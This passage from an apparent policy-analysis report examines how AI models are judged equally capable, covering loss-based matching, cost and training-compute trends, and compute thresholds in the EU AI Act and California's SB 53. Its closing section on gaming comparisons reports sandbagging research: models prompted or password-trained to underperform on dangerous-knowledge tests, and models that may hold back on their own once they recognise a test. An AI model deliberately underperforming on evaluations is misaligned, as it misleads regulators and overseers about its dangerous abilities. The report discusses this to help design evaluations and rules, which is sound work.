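The formula fits well, with an R² of 0.90, but many formulas containing loss and release date would predict ECI scores fairly well, because loss tends to improve with later release dates. This correlation also makes their effects harder to separate. The interval may understate the uncertainty, because there are only 19 models and some come from the same developers. Ivanov found that using models from a single developer could change the estimate considerably, although it stayed within that analysis's error bars.

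The estimate may not apply to closed models or to older ones without reasoning training, such as GPT-4. It also comes from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Ivanov infers that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress if the result transfers, but this could overstate the cap's effect. Under a cap, developers would move people and computing power into later training, and ability at a fixed loss might then rise faster than it did in these data.

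In Ivanov's data, the result hardly changed between code, web pages and other text. This supports OpenAI's approach of measuring loss only on code, which critics had objected to because newer models see more code in training. Losses on individual data sets agreed less closely, so a comparison of two particular models should still use several kinds of text.

### Retrained copies of GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, can be used for a small test of whether prediction loss measures how well one model matches another. Its weights are public, so anyone can run the original and a copy side by side. It is also a base model with no reinforcement learning, so Kaplan's main objection does not apply.

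In nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source project for training small language models, a new model counts as matching GPT-2 once its average score on 22 benchmarks, adjusted for guessing, passes GPT-2's. The project does not use loss for this decision. Karpathy estimates that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. In early 2026, he put the cost of matching it at about $73, for roughly three hours on eight H100 chips.

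These figures give the price of reaching GPT-2's average score across the 22 benchmarks, not of matching it on each one. The rule also has no margin, so a slightly worse copy could pass on a lucky run.

Prediction loss is not necessarily a safer rule than tests. Thomas (2026) trained copies of GPT-2 that had a lower loss than the original but followed instructions worse. Judged by loss, these copies would have counted as matches, but someone who wanted a basis for an assistant would have preferred the original. One possible explanation is that the test text was more like the copies' training data than GPT-2's, which would have helped the copies predict that text without necessarily helping them with anything else.

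These results show that a model's loss can fail to reflect its usefulness even without reinforcement learning. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so we cannot infer from them how often this happens with large models.

### What equal loss can certify

Equal loss can show that two base models are about equally good at predicting a particular kind of text, provided the text is new to both models and testers report the loss in bits per byte. It is the strongest evidence of equal ability on other tasks when the models also had similar training data and the same design, because such models tend to do about equally well on those tasks even if their sizes differ. A developer can therefore use loss to check whether a cheaper way of pretraining produces an equally good base model. Models from different years usually differ in both training data and design, so equal loss is weaker evidence that they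 match on other tasks.

The two one-sided tests work for loss as they do for benchmark scores. Testers calculate the difference in loss for each document and treat documents, not tokens, as the independent observations. A large and varied collection of documents narrows the confidence interval, but the margin is hard to choose because users never notice loss directly. Converting a loss difference into time helps only a little, because on OpenAI's scale a difference of 0.01 represented more than five months of progress before February 2026 and about three weeks afterward.

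An average over all tokens can also hide a large decline in one ability. Suppose 2% of the tokens in a text depend on factual recall, and the candidate gives the correct token a probability of 18% where the reference gives it 50%. This raises the candidate's average loss by only 0.02. The candidate can offset this by giving the correct token a probability about 2% higher, in relative terms, everywhere else. A small successor with weak factual recall could match a large reference on loss in this way, so testers who care about recall should measure loss on those tokens separately or ask factual questions.

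For finished models, equal prediction loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for a match. Reinforcement learning can make up for a worse base model, as it did for o3 against GPT-4.5, and it can make two models differ in ability even if their base models are equally good. Showing that a finished model matches an earlier one therefore still requires testing what both can do.

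## Turning matched models into a cost trend

Testers can calculate how fast costs fell from a matched pair of models if they know what each model cost and how far apart the two were released. If the candidate costs a hundredth as much as the reference and came out two years later, the cost fell by a factor of 10 a year, because 10 × 10 = 100. Researchers rarely build trends from pairs that have passed an equivalence test. They hold capability fixed in looser ways, and partly because those ways differ, published estimates of the yearly fall in the price of running a model range from a factor of less than 2 to a factor of 900.

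### Three ways to hold capability fixed

The simplest method is to set a minimum score and follow the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Epoch AI did this on six benchmarks, using the scores of well-known models as the minimums. For each minimum, it listed the models that reached it at a new low price and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price over time. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. A year later, Claude 3 Haiku reached the same score for $0.50, and in December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 passed it for $0.12. On the fitted line, the price falls by a factor of 40 a year. The first and last prices alone give a factor of about 27. The fitted rate is higher because the line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's.

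Across the scores Epoch AI used, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Its table of fitted prices shows that the slowest decline was for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on HumanEval, based on six models over 18 months, and the fastest was for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, based on only four models over seven months. The price fell by a factor of about 62 in those seven months, so the yearly figure of 900 assumes that the decline would continue at the same pace for another five. Epoch AI doubts that the fastest declines will last.

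Appenzeller (2024) used a similar method in *Welcome to LLMflation*, written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. From MMLU scores, he estimated that the cost of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 10 a year, but he acknowledged that some models may have been trained on the test questions.

A minimum score works like a non-inferiority test with no margin and no confidence interval. If scores have a standard error of 3 points, a model whose true score is 3 points below the minimum will reach it about one time in six. With dozens of cheap models on sale, some will pass by luck, and just one of them can set the price used in the trend. The method can also overstate the price. Phi 4 scored 53%, far above GPT-4, so a weaker and cheaper model might have been enough.

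A second method is regression, which uses models with different scores and adjusts for the difference. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + ε

Here the price is the cost of running the whole benchmark once, t is the date in years, and ε is noise. β₁ measures how price rises with score, and β₂ is the yearly change in log price among models with the same score. With natural logarithms, a β₂ of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. This works even if no two models have the same score, but it assumes that prices fall at the same rate at every level of ability.

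Gundlach and colleagues took prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. They took the number of tokens each model used from Epoch AI. The data included 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified. The main results leave out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one.

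| Benchmark | Prices used in main result | Yearly fall in price (factor) | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 |
| Mock AIME | 42 | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 |

A factor below 1 means the price rose, so the SWE-bench Verified data do not establish that it fell. The intervals for all three benchmarks are probably too narrow, because a model whose price changed several times counts as several independent observations.

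The third method sorts models into bands by score and tracks the lowest price in each band over time. When Gundlach and colleagues did this for GPQA Diamond, the price fell by a factor of 1.7 a year in the lowest band and 31 in the highest. The regression's figure of 5.3 is therefore a poor guide to how fast prices fall for either weak or strong models. However, banding can match unequal models, such as one that scores 41% and one that scores 59% in the band from 40% to 60%.

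The method affects the estimated trend even when the prices come from the same source. In an earlier analysis of open-weight models, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated that prices fell by a factor of about 12 a year using bands, but 3 to 4 using regression. Part of the difference comes from the choice of models, because the band estimate used only record-low prices while the regression used every model with a middling score.

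Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their main estimates are so far below Epoch AI's highest ones. They measured the cost of a whole benchmark run instead of the price per token, their data start later and so miss a possibly unusual early period, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The later start cannot explain Epoch AI's figure of 900, because the models behind it came out between May and December 2024, well within the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Epoch AI's small number of models and its use of token prices are more likely explanations.

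### Price per token and price per task

The price per token can fall while the price of getting something done rises. Users who can recognize a wrong answer and try again pay, on average,

cost per completed task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / success rate

Suppose two matched models each solve half of a set of tasks, and input costs are negligible. The older one writes 500 tokens per attempt at $10 per million, and the newer one writes 8,000 tokens at $1 per million. The price per token has fallen by a factor of 10, but the cost per solved task has risen from 1 cent to 1.6 cents.

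Epoch AI's blended price gives most of the weight to input. In their earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices, so the blended price exaggerates the savings for work that consists mostly of output. This is a practical problem with reasoning models because their answers are so long.

Estimates of how fast costs fall still vary widely between tasks. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study by Erol and others in which the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH-500 but only 3.2 on AIME 2024. On the programming benchmark WeirdML, the cost of reaching a given accuracy often fell by a factor of more than 100 in two years, according to *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every*.

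The price of last year's capability follows a different trend from the price of the best capability available. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because each new record took a larger model or more reasoning. A company that always buys the best model will therefore see its costs rise.

### Separating hardware, competition and algorithms

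A falling price can reflect cheaper chips, lower profit margins or more efficient models. A forecaster needs to know which, because profit margins can only shrink so far.

Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models to remove the effect of profit margins. Anyone with suitable hardware can sell access to these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell by a factor of 5.3 a year for all models and 4.6 for open-weight ones. Dividing the first by the second gives a factor of about 1.15 for competition. After also removing estimated hardware progress, they attribute a factor of 3.2 a year to algorithms, which here include better training data and distillation.

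The hardware correction contains a small error. According to the title of the study they cite for it, performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, so they should have divided by 1.3, but they multiplied by 0.7, which is the same as dividing by 1.43. Dividing by 1.3 gives 3.5 on GPQA Diamond and 3.6 on the Mock AIME, so their conclusion of "around 3×" hardly changes.

In their earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues arrived at the range of 3 to 12 by comparing the prices of old and new models on the same date. They didn't need to correct for hardware because sellers were running all the models on current hardware at that time.

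The estimate for competition is much less certain. On the Mock AIME, the same calculation gives a factor of 2.5, and the confidence intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap on both benchmarks. Sellers also trade price against speed, so even the lowest price for an open-weight model may not equal the cost of running it.

A bigger concern is that the result depends heavily on which open-weight models are included. When the GPQA regression includes all of them instead of only the most cost-effective, the estimated price decline is only a factor of 1.2 a year, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4. Cheaper hardware alone could account for that. Gundlach and colleagues suggest developers built the other models for different purposes, such as speed. This is plausible, but it means the factor of 3 describes the most cost-effective models for one kind of task, not the typical model.

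### How much less compute it takes to train a match

The cost of training an equally capable model follows a separate trend. Ho and colleagues estimated it from their capability scores with the equation

C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute and log is the natural logarithm. The coefficient k measures how much capability rises with compute. At their central value of 0.168, doubling the compute adds 0.168 × 0.69, or 0.12 units. The term b covers everything else that makes training more effective, such as better data and model designs.

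Compute and training methods have improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within families of models that Meta had trained in the same way but at different sizes. They then calculated b for other models and found that it had risen by 0.297 units a year among the most capable ones. If b rises by 0.297 and capability stays the same, k log F has to fall by 0.297. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of

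exp(0.297 / 0.168) = 5.9

or about 6 a year. The true figure could be very different, because the estimate of k comes from only twelve models in three families.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain in b | Yearly fall in compute (factor) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

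The full range is therefore 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the result for Llama 3.1 but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also estimated k from every model with known training compute, which gave a factor of 2.7. That is probably too low, because this approach counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute.

As a check, Ho and colleagues matched models directly. They took a band of capability 0.3 units wide, found the first model in it, then looked for later models in the band that used less compute than any before them. If there were at least three models, they fitted a line. Across ten overlapping bands, the estimated yearly reduction in compute ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400, with a median of about 10. They consider this method unreliable. It also tends to exaggerate progress, because choosing models that used the least compute favors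 those near the bottom of the band.

### Why newer estimates disagree

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, used similar matching and found even faster rates. It measured capability with Artificial Analysis's index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell by a factor of about 60 a year in a weighted average across levels, and the median was 16. After considering other evidence, the author estimated a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

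At one capability level, the estimate was nearly 30,000 a year. Grok 3 was the first model to reach that level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. Training methods did not improve tenfold in a week, so Grok 3 probably used far more compute than it needed. The median is a better summary than the average because it is less sensitive to outliers like this. When the author removed Grok 3 and another model that a critic had questioned, the average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16.

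In replies to the study, the same critic pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks or on the benchmark questions. Many also reason at length, which moves some of the cost from training to use. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B outperforms Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but it costs more to run because it writes many more tokens. Even so, the critic agreed that a factor of 3 a year is too low an estimate of this kind of progress.

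One reason to expect a higher figure is that the study measures catch-up, which is how quickly later developers can reach a level that someone has already reached. These developers can train on the output of stronger models and copy methods known to work. Progress at the frontier is how much better the best models would become with the same compute, and developers there have no stronger model to distill from. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because the compute for a model's final training run does not include the compute used to produce the stronger model it learned from. A comparison between an old reference and a later candidate measures catch-up, so forecasters should not use it to measure progress at the frontier.

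The rate also depends on the scale of training. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with old and new designs and compared the compute each needed to reach the same prediction loss. The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

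They estimate that efficiency rose by a factor of 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of 2.1 a year, when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the level the compute trend for notable models had reached by 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and others had estimated a factor of 22,000 over that period. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the newer estimate comes from changes that help more at larger scales. For a small training run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only a factor of 20. The extrapolation is long, since none of the models they trained had more than 29 million weights, but it suggests that a single yearly factor cannot describe both small and large models.

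The choice of reference can determine whether there seems to be any progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their weights for each token. The efficiency of these models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to transformers that use all their weights, so the yearly improvement is zero by that measure. For the same reason, the trend in the cost of retraining GPT-2, which has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year with cheaper chips included, may be a poor guide to the cost of retraining GPT-4.

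Forecasters can't multiply the gains from separate inventions to get their combined effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested individual changes whose savings multiply to a factor of 21.7, but models that combined those changes saved only a factor of 7.9.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates, which correspond to halving times of 6 to 8 months, or a factor of roughly 3 to 4 a year. They do not confirm each other, because one is about pretraining, one is about the price of running models, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

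*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. It examines whether AI research could keep accelerating itself without more computing power or more people. This happened in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Errors in matching models can therefore affect forecasts of whether AI research will keep accelerating, as well as forecasts of price.

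### How a matching error affects the trend

Suppose testers declare a match, but the candidate is e units less capable than the reference. To close the gap with more compute, its developer would have to raise k log F by e, which means multiplying the compute, F, by exp(e/k). The apparent saving is therefore too large by the same factor.

If the two models are T years apart, the apparent yearly factor is

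exp((0.297 + e/T) / 0.168)

The table uses the central estimates of Ho and colleagues, for which the true factor is 5.9.

| Error in capability (e) | Error in the compute ratio (factor) | Apparent yearly factor, models one year apart | Apparent yearly factor, models four years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| 0.12 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.3 | 6.0 | 34.9 | 9.2 |

An error of 0.12 is as large as the possible bias in developer-reported benchmarks discussed earlier, and 0.3 is the width of the bands that Ho and colleagues used. Over one year, an error of 0.3 in the candidate's favor turns a factor of 6 into 35, and the same error in the other direction makes progress appear to be zero. Over four years, these errors would put the apparent annual factor between 3.7 and 9.2. Periods shorter than a year magnify the error, since a factor of 6 gained in six months becomes 36 a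 year. This may explain some of the very high results from direct matching.

The error in the compute ratio also depends on k. An error of 0.3 changes the ratio by a factor of 4.5 if k is 0.20 and by a factor of 12 if k is 0.12.

The formula can help testers choose a margin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index and 0.84 units apart on the scale that Ho and colleagues used. A margin of 3 points is therefore roughly 0.13 units, so the compute ratio could be wrong by a factor of about 2. That error may be acceptable for models released four years apart but not for models released in the same year.

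Using many pairs reduces random error. The earlier rough estimate of the standard error for the gap between two models was 0.21 units, or a factor of 3.5 in compute. Averaging 25 independent pairs would reduce this to a factor of about 1.3. But pairs that share a reference model are not independent, because an error in that model's score affects every pair that includes it.

Averaging does not remove a bias that favors later models, and a longer period reduces its effect on the yearly factor only if the bias stays the same size. If contamination or practice on the test adds another 0.1 units to newer models' scores every year, the yearly factor is 1.8 times too high no matter how long the period is.

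Small errors can matter even more for the price of running a model, because models of similar capability can have very different prices. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini came out two months apart and differ by 0.11 units, but GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens and GPT-4o mini $0.26. A tester who accepted gaps of up to 0.15 units would conclude that the price of GPT-4o's capability had fallen by a factor of 29 in two months.

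### What official price statistics do about changing products

Statistical offices face a similar problem with products such as computers, which improve so quickly that shops rarely sell the same one for long. The offices have two main ways to separate price changes from quality changes.

The matched-model method compares the price of exactly the same product on two dates. A "model" here is a specific product, such as a particular laptop, so "matched" does not mean that two different products are equal in quality. Statisticians average the price changes of all products sold on both dates, then multiply the averages from successive periods together, which is called chaining. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize* describes a weekly index of this kind covering 1,752 AI services from 44 vendors.

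This method works badly for AI because developers usually lower prices by releasing a new model and leaving the old one's price unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data of a developer changing the price of an existing proprietary model. An index that followed each of those models separately would have stayed almost flat, while customers who switched models saved a great deal.

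Statisticians can link a new product to an old one while both are on sale by assuming that the difference in price reflects a difference in quality. When GPT-4o mini came out, GPT-4 cost about 144 times as much. An index linked this way would attribute the whole gap to quality and record no fall in price. If the two models were equally good, the index should instead record a fall by a factor of about 144. Choosing between these results requires evidence of whether the models match, which price data alone cannot provide.

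The quality-adjusted method, also called hedonic regression, estimates how price depends on a product's features, such as a laptop's memory and processor speed, and then measures how prices change over time with those features held constant. The regression on score and date is a hedonic regression with one feature, the benchmark score. It can use new models immediately and does not need pairs, but it misses any quality the score doesn't measure. If cheap new models are worse at recalling facts, the regression counts part of that loss as a fall in price. It also exaggerates the fall if training on the test has inflated newer models' scores.

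Official indexes usually give more weight to products people spend more on. The AI trends described here mostly follow the cheapest model at each level, whether or not anyone uses it, so they measure the best price available to someone willing to switch. That price can fall much faster than the average price customers pay.

Measuring prices within a fixed market tier gives yet another trend. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, so they fall by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 a year, respectively. Economy models are far better now than a few years ago, so these figures understate how fast the price of a fixed capability has fallen. They are more useful to a company that plans to keep buying from the same tier.

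Hedonic regression is the better method for estimating a general trend in AI prices when there are enough models, with separate estimates for weak and strong ones. Carefully tested pairs of models are useful for checking the result, and for claims about the capability of one particular model.

### What a cost claim should report

Anyone who reports a cost trend should state:

- the capability held fixed, including the version of the reference model, the test or scale, and the margin
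- the kind of cost, such as the price per token, the price per completed task or the compute used in training
- the dates, the number of models and the rule for choosing them
- the uncertainty from matching, converted into a factor of cost, and the value of k if the claim is about training
- whether the trend includes cheaper hardware, lower profit margins and the help that later developers got from stronger models
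- any important ability that the test leaves out, such as factual recall

In Epoch AI's data, the lowest price per million tokens among tested models scoring at least 33% on GPQA Diamond fell from $37.50 in March 2023 to $0.12 in December 2024. Showing that everything GPT-4 could do became about 300 times cheaper would also require evidence that the cheaper model matches GPT-4 on other abilities, and a count of the tokens each model needs to finish the same work.

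## Writing rules tied to an earlier model's capability

Lawmakers often use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate, so training methods that need less compute change which models the laws cover. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and presumes that any general-purpose model above it belongs in the most strictly regulated class. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

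SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, though the National Law Review notes that some provisions start a year later. The EU's rules for these models became enforceable on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

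### How compute thresholds drift

Suppose a legislature sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP because models trained with that much compute have an ability it worries about. If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of f each year, then after t years a developer can reach it with 10^26 / f^t FLOP. The table uses two values of f from the range of published estimates.

| Years after the law passes | Compute needed, factor of 3 a year | Compute needed, factor of 6 a year |
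|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A legislature could write a law whose threshold falls over time, but it would have to choose the rate, and after three years these two rates would give thresholds that differ by a factor of 8.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. If GPT-4 was typical of its time, developers could have matched it with less than 10^25 FLOP within five to eight months.

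On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These include some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov notes that because McCandlish said "most", the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

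In a note that Willison (2025) published, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that it expected future models to be much bigger. Kaplan now thinks, however, that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP. Developers would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments and generating training data, but a limit on single runs does not cover most of that.

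Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. That would offset about 15 months of progress at a factor of 6 a year, or 25 months at a factor of 3. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

A fixed line also has the opposite problem, because it covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, the hardware cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run falls by nearly three-quarters in five years. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, made this objection to a draft federal bill with a 10^25 line. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes him as saying that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".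 A revenue threshold would meet much of this objection. SB 53's heaviest duties, for example, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California cannot quickly change which models and developers its frontier AI law covers. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions by regulation. The California Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and it seeks views on the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" through its public-input form, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Under the California Legislature's text of SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, a state agency would have updated the bill's definition every year. The EU is more flexible because the Commission can amend the threshold to reflect better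 algorithms or hardware without a new act of parliament.

### Clauses that compare models directly

The AI Act uses a compute threshold as a proxy for comparing models. Article 51 puts a model in the strictest class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

Above 10^25 FLOP, the developer bears the burden of proof. It has to notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Below that threshold, the Commission has to show that the model poses systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including benchmark results but also the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the number of users. The Commission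 could therefore designate a model partly because it is popular.

Article 3 does not define "match". It sets no margin, names no benchmark, and does not specify how many models count as "the most advanced". It is also unclear whether unreleased models count. 机器之心 reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, while its best released model scored 179.4. If only public results are "recorded", the reference is already several months out of date.

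The EU's code of practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the Act, contains a more detailed comparison. A developer can skip some requirements, including evaluation by outside experts, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already judged acceptable. The developer must show that:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause serious harm
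- the new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a "negligible margin of error"
- it knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would increase the risk

The developer chooses the reference and the benchmarks, within limits, and runs the tests itself. The code does not define how large a negligible margin is, and the result depends heavily on it. Suppose the developer compares two equally capable models on ten benchmarks with unrelated errors. If the new model fails whenever it scores higher on any benchmark, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. If the margin is one standard error of the gap, the chance is 18%. Developers therefore have a reason to use few benchmarks, or to treat a gap as negligible whenever it is not statistically significant. The second approach makes it easier to pass with small, noisy tests.

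A saturated benchmark is even more lenient. If the reference model scores 98%, no later model can beat it by more than 2 points, so every later model will look "similarly safe". The code requires benchmarks to be at least state of the art, and regulators should read this as excluding any test on which the reference model scores near the maximum.

The United States briefly had a comparison clause in its export controls. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. It exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because a foreign buyer could download the open one. An exporter claiming the exemption would have had to show that its model was weaker, but the rule specified no benchmark or margin for the comparison. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements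 took effect, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

Developers have also written comparisons into their own safety policies. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last model fully assessed. This meant at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of improvements in later training and elicitation. OpenAI's 2023 framework set the threshold at a twofold increase in effective compute, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set it at a sixfold increase.

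By a rough central estimate of how capability rises with compute, these factors of 2, 4 and 6 correspond to about 3, 5.5 and 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The leading models gain 14 points a year, so they would cross Anthropic's threshold about every five months. Effective compute is hard to calculate when reinforcement learning contributes much of the improvement, and outsiders usually cannot check the developer's calculation.

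These policies also set absolute limits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, explains that developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. Under such a policy, developers use the comparison with an earlier model to decide when to test again, and the absolute limit to decide what to do next. This seems sensible, because being better than last year's model is not dangerous in itself.

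### Fixed and moving references

"The most advanced models" refers to different models each year, while "as capable as GPT-5" sets a fixed standard. For example, GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A rule covering models within 10 points of the leader would have applied to a new model with the same score when GPT-5 was leading, but not nine months later, when the leader was more than 10 points ahead. A rule covering every model that scores at least 150 would still apply to it.

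A moving reference keeps the number of regulated developers fairly stable. It suits rules meant to give governments early knowledge of new abilities, since those usually appear first at the frontier, but it is a poor fit for dangers that begin at a fixed level of capability. If GPT-5's level of skill were enough to help someone build a weapon, it would still be enough after better models came out, and by then many more people could afford a model that capable. A moving reference made sense for the exemption in the US export rule, because restricting a closed model achieves little once an equally good one is free to download.

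A fixed reference keeps the danger level constant but covers more models every year. If the compute needed to match the reference falls by a factor of 6 a year, it drops to less than 1% of the original within three years. A rule that began with five companies could end up covering university laboratories and hobbyists. Legislators may want this if the ability is dangerous enough, but they need to plan for it, because requiring a detailed safety report that a large company can easily afford could stop a small one from releasing anything.

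Fixed references also become harder to test against once the earlier model is retired. A law written in 2023 that covered any model "as capable as GPT-4" would now depend on old results, because GPT-4 has been retired. A law with a fixed reference should name the dated version and require its developer to deposit the weights with the regulator, or at least the model's answers to a set of private questions. Another option is to use the earlier model only once, to set a passing score on a specified test, and have the law refer to that score. The regulator will still have to replace the test when its questions leak.

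### How developers can game a comparison

A rule that applies only above a certain capability gives developers a reason to want a low score, although they usually want their models to do well on tests. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that a model can easily be made to do badly on chosen tests. They prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general tests. They also trained open models to hide such knowledge unless the prompt contained a password, and found that models could aim for a particular score. A developer could use the same technique to keep a model's score just below a rule's threshold.

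A developer doesn't have to go that far. It can use a weak prompt, a short thinking budget or a poor harness, and still truthfully say that it ran the test. Even an honest developer has little reason to look hard for the settings that would make a rule apply to its model. Some models may also underperform without being told to, if they recognize a test and have learned that a high score leads to restrictions.

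Kaplan argues that developers are unlikely to manipulate general capability scores, because they would have to make the product worse or lie about it. This is a good argument for using a broad index, but it does not apply to most dangerous abilities. Few customers would complain if a model did badly on questions about making pathogens, so a developer could hide that knowledge with almost no harm to its business.

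Outside testers can counter this by trying to raise the score themselves. Briefly training a model on correct answers often brings back an ability it has been hiding, but testers need access to the weights or to a service for training the model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place outside evaluators in the company, with access comparable to its internal risk teams'. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Such evaluators could also test internal models, which a rule that applies only at release would not cover.

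Developers can also manipulate a comparison through their choice of tests and settings. In the comparison that 机器之心 describes, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the configuration available to the public. Anthropic had little choice about this and disclosed it, but the difference favors Claude. Under a rule that exempts weaker models, a developer could instead gain by giving the reference model the better configuration.

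A model can also become more capable after it passes. Users can give it better prompts and tools, and anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a company could therefore use nearly 10^25 FLOP for further training without taking on the developer's duties. Well-chosen reinforcement learning might add a dangerous skill with far less compute.

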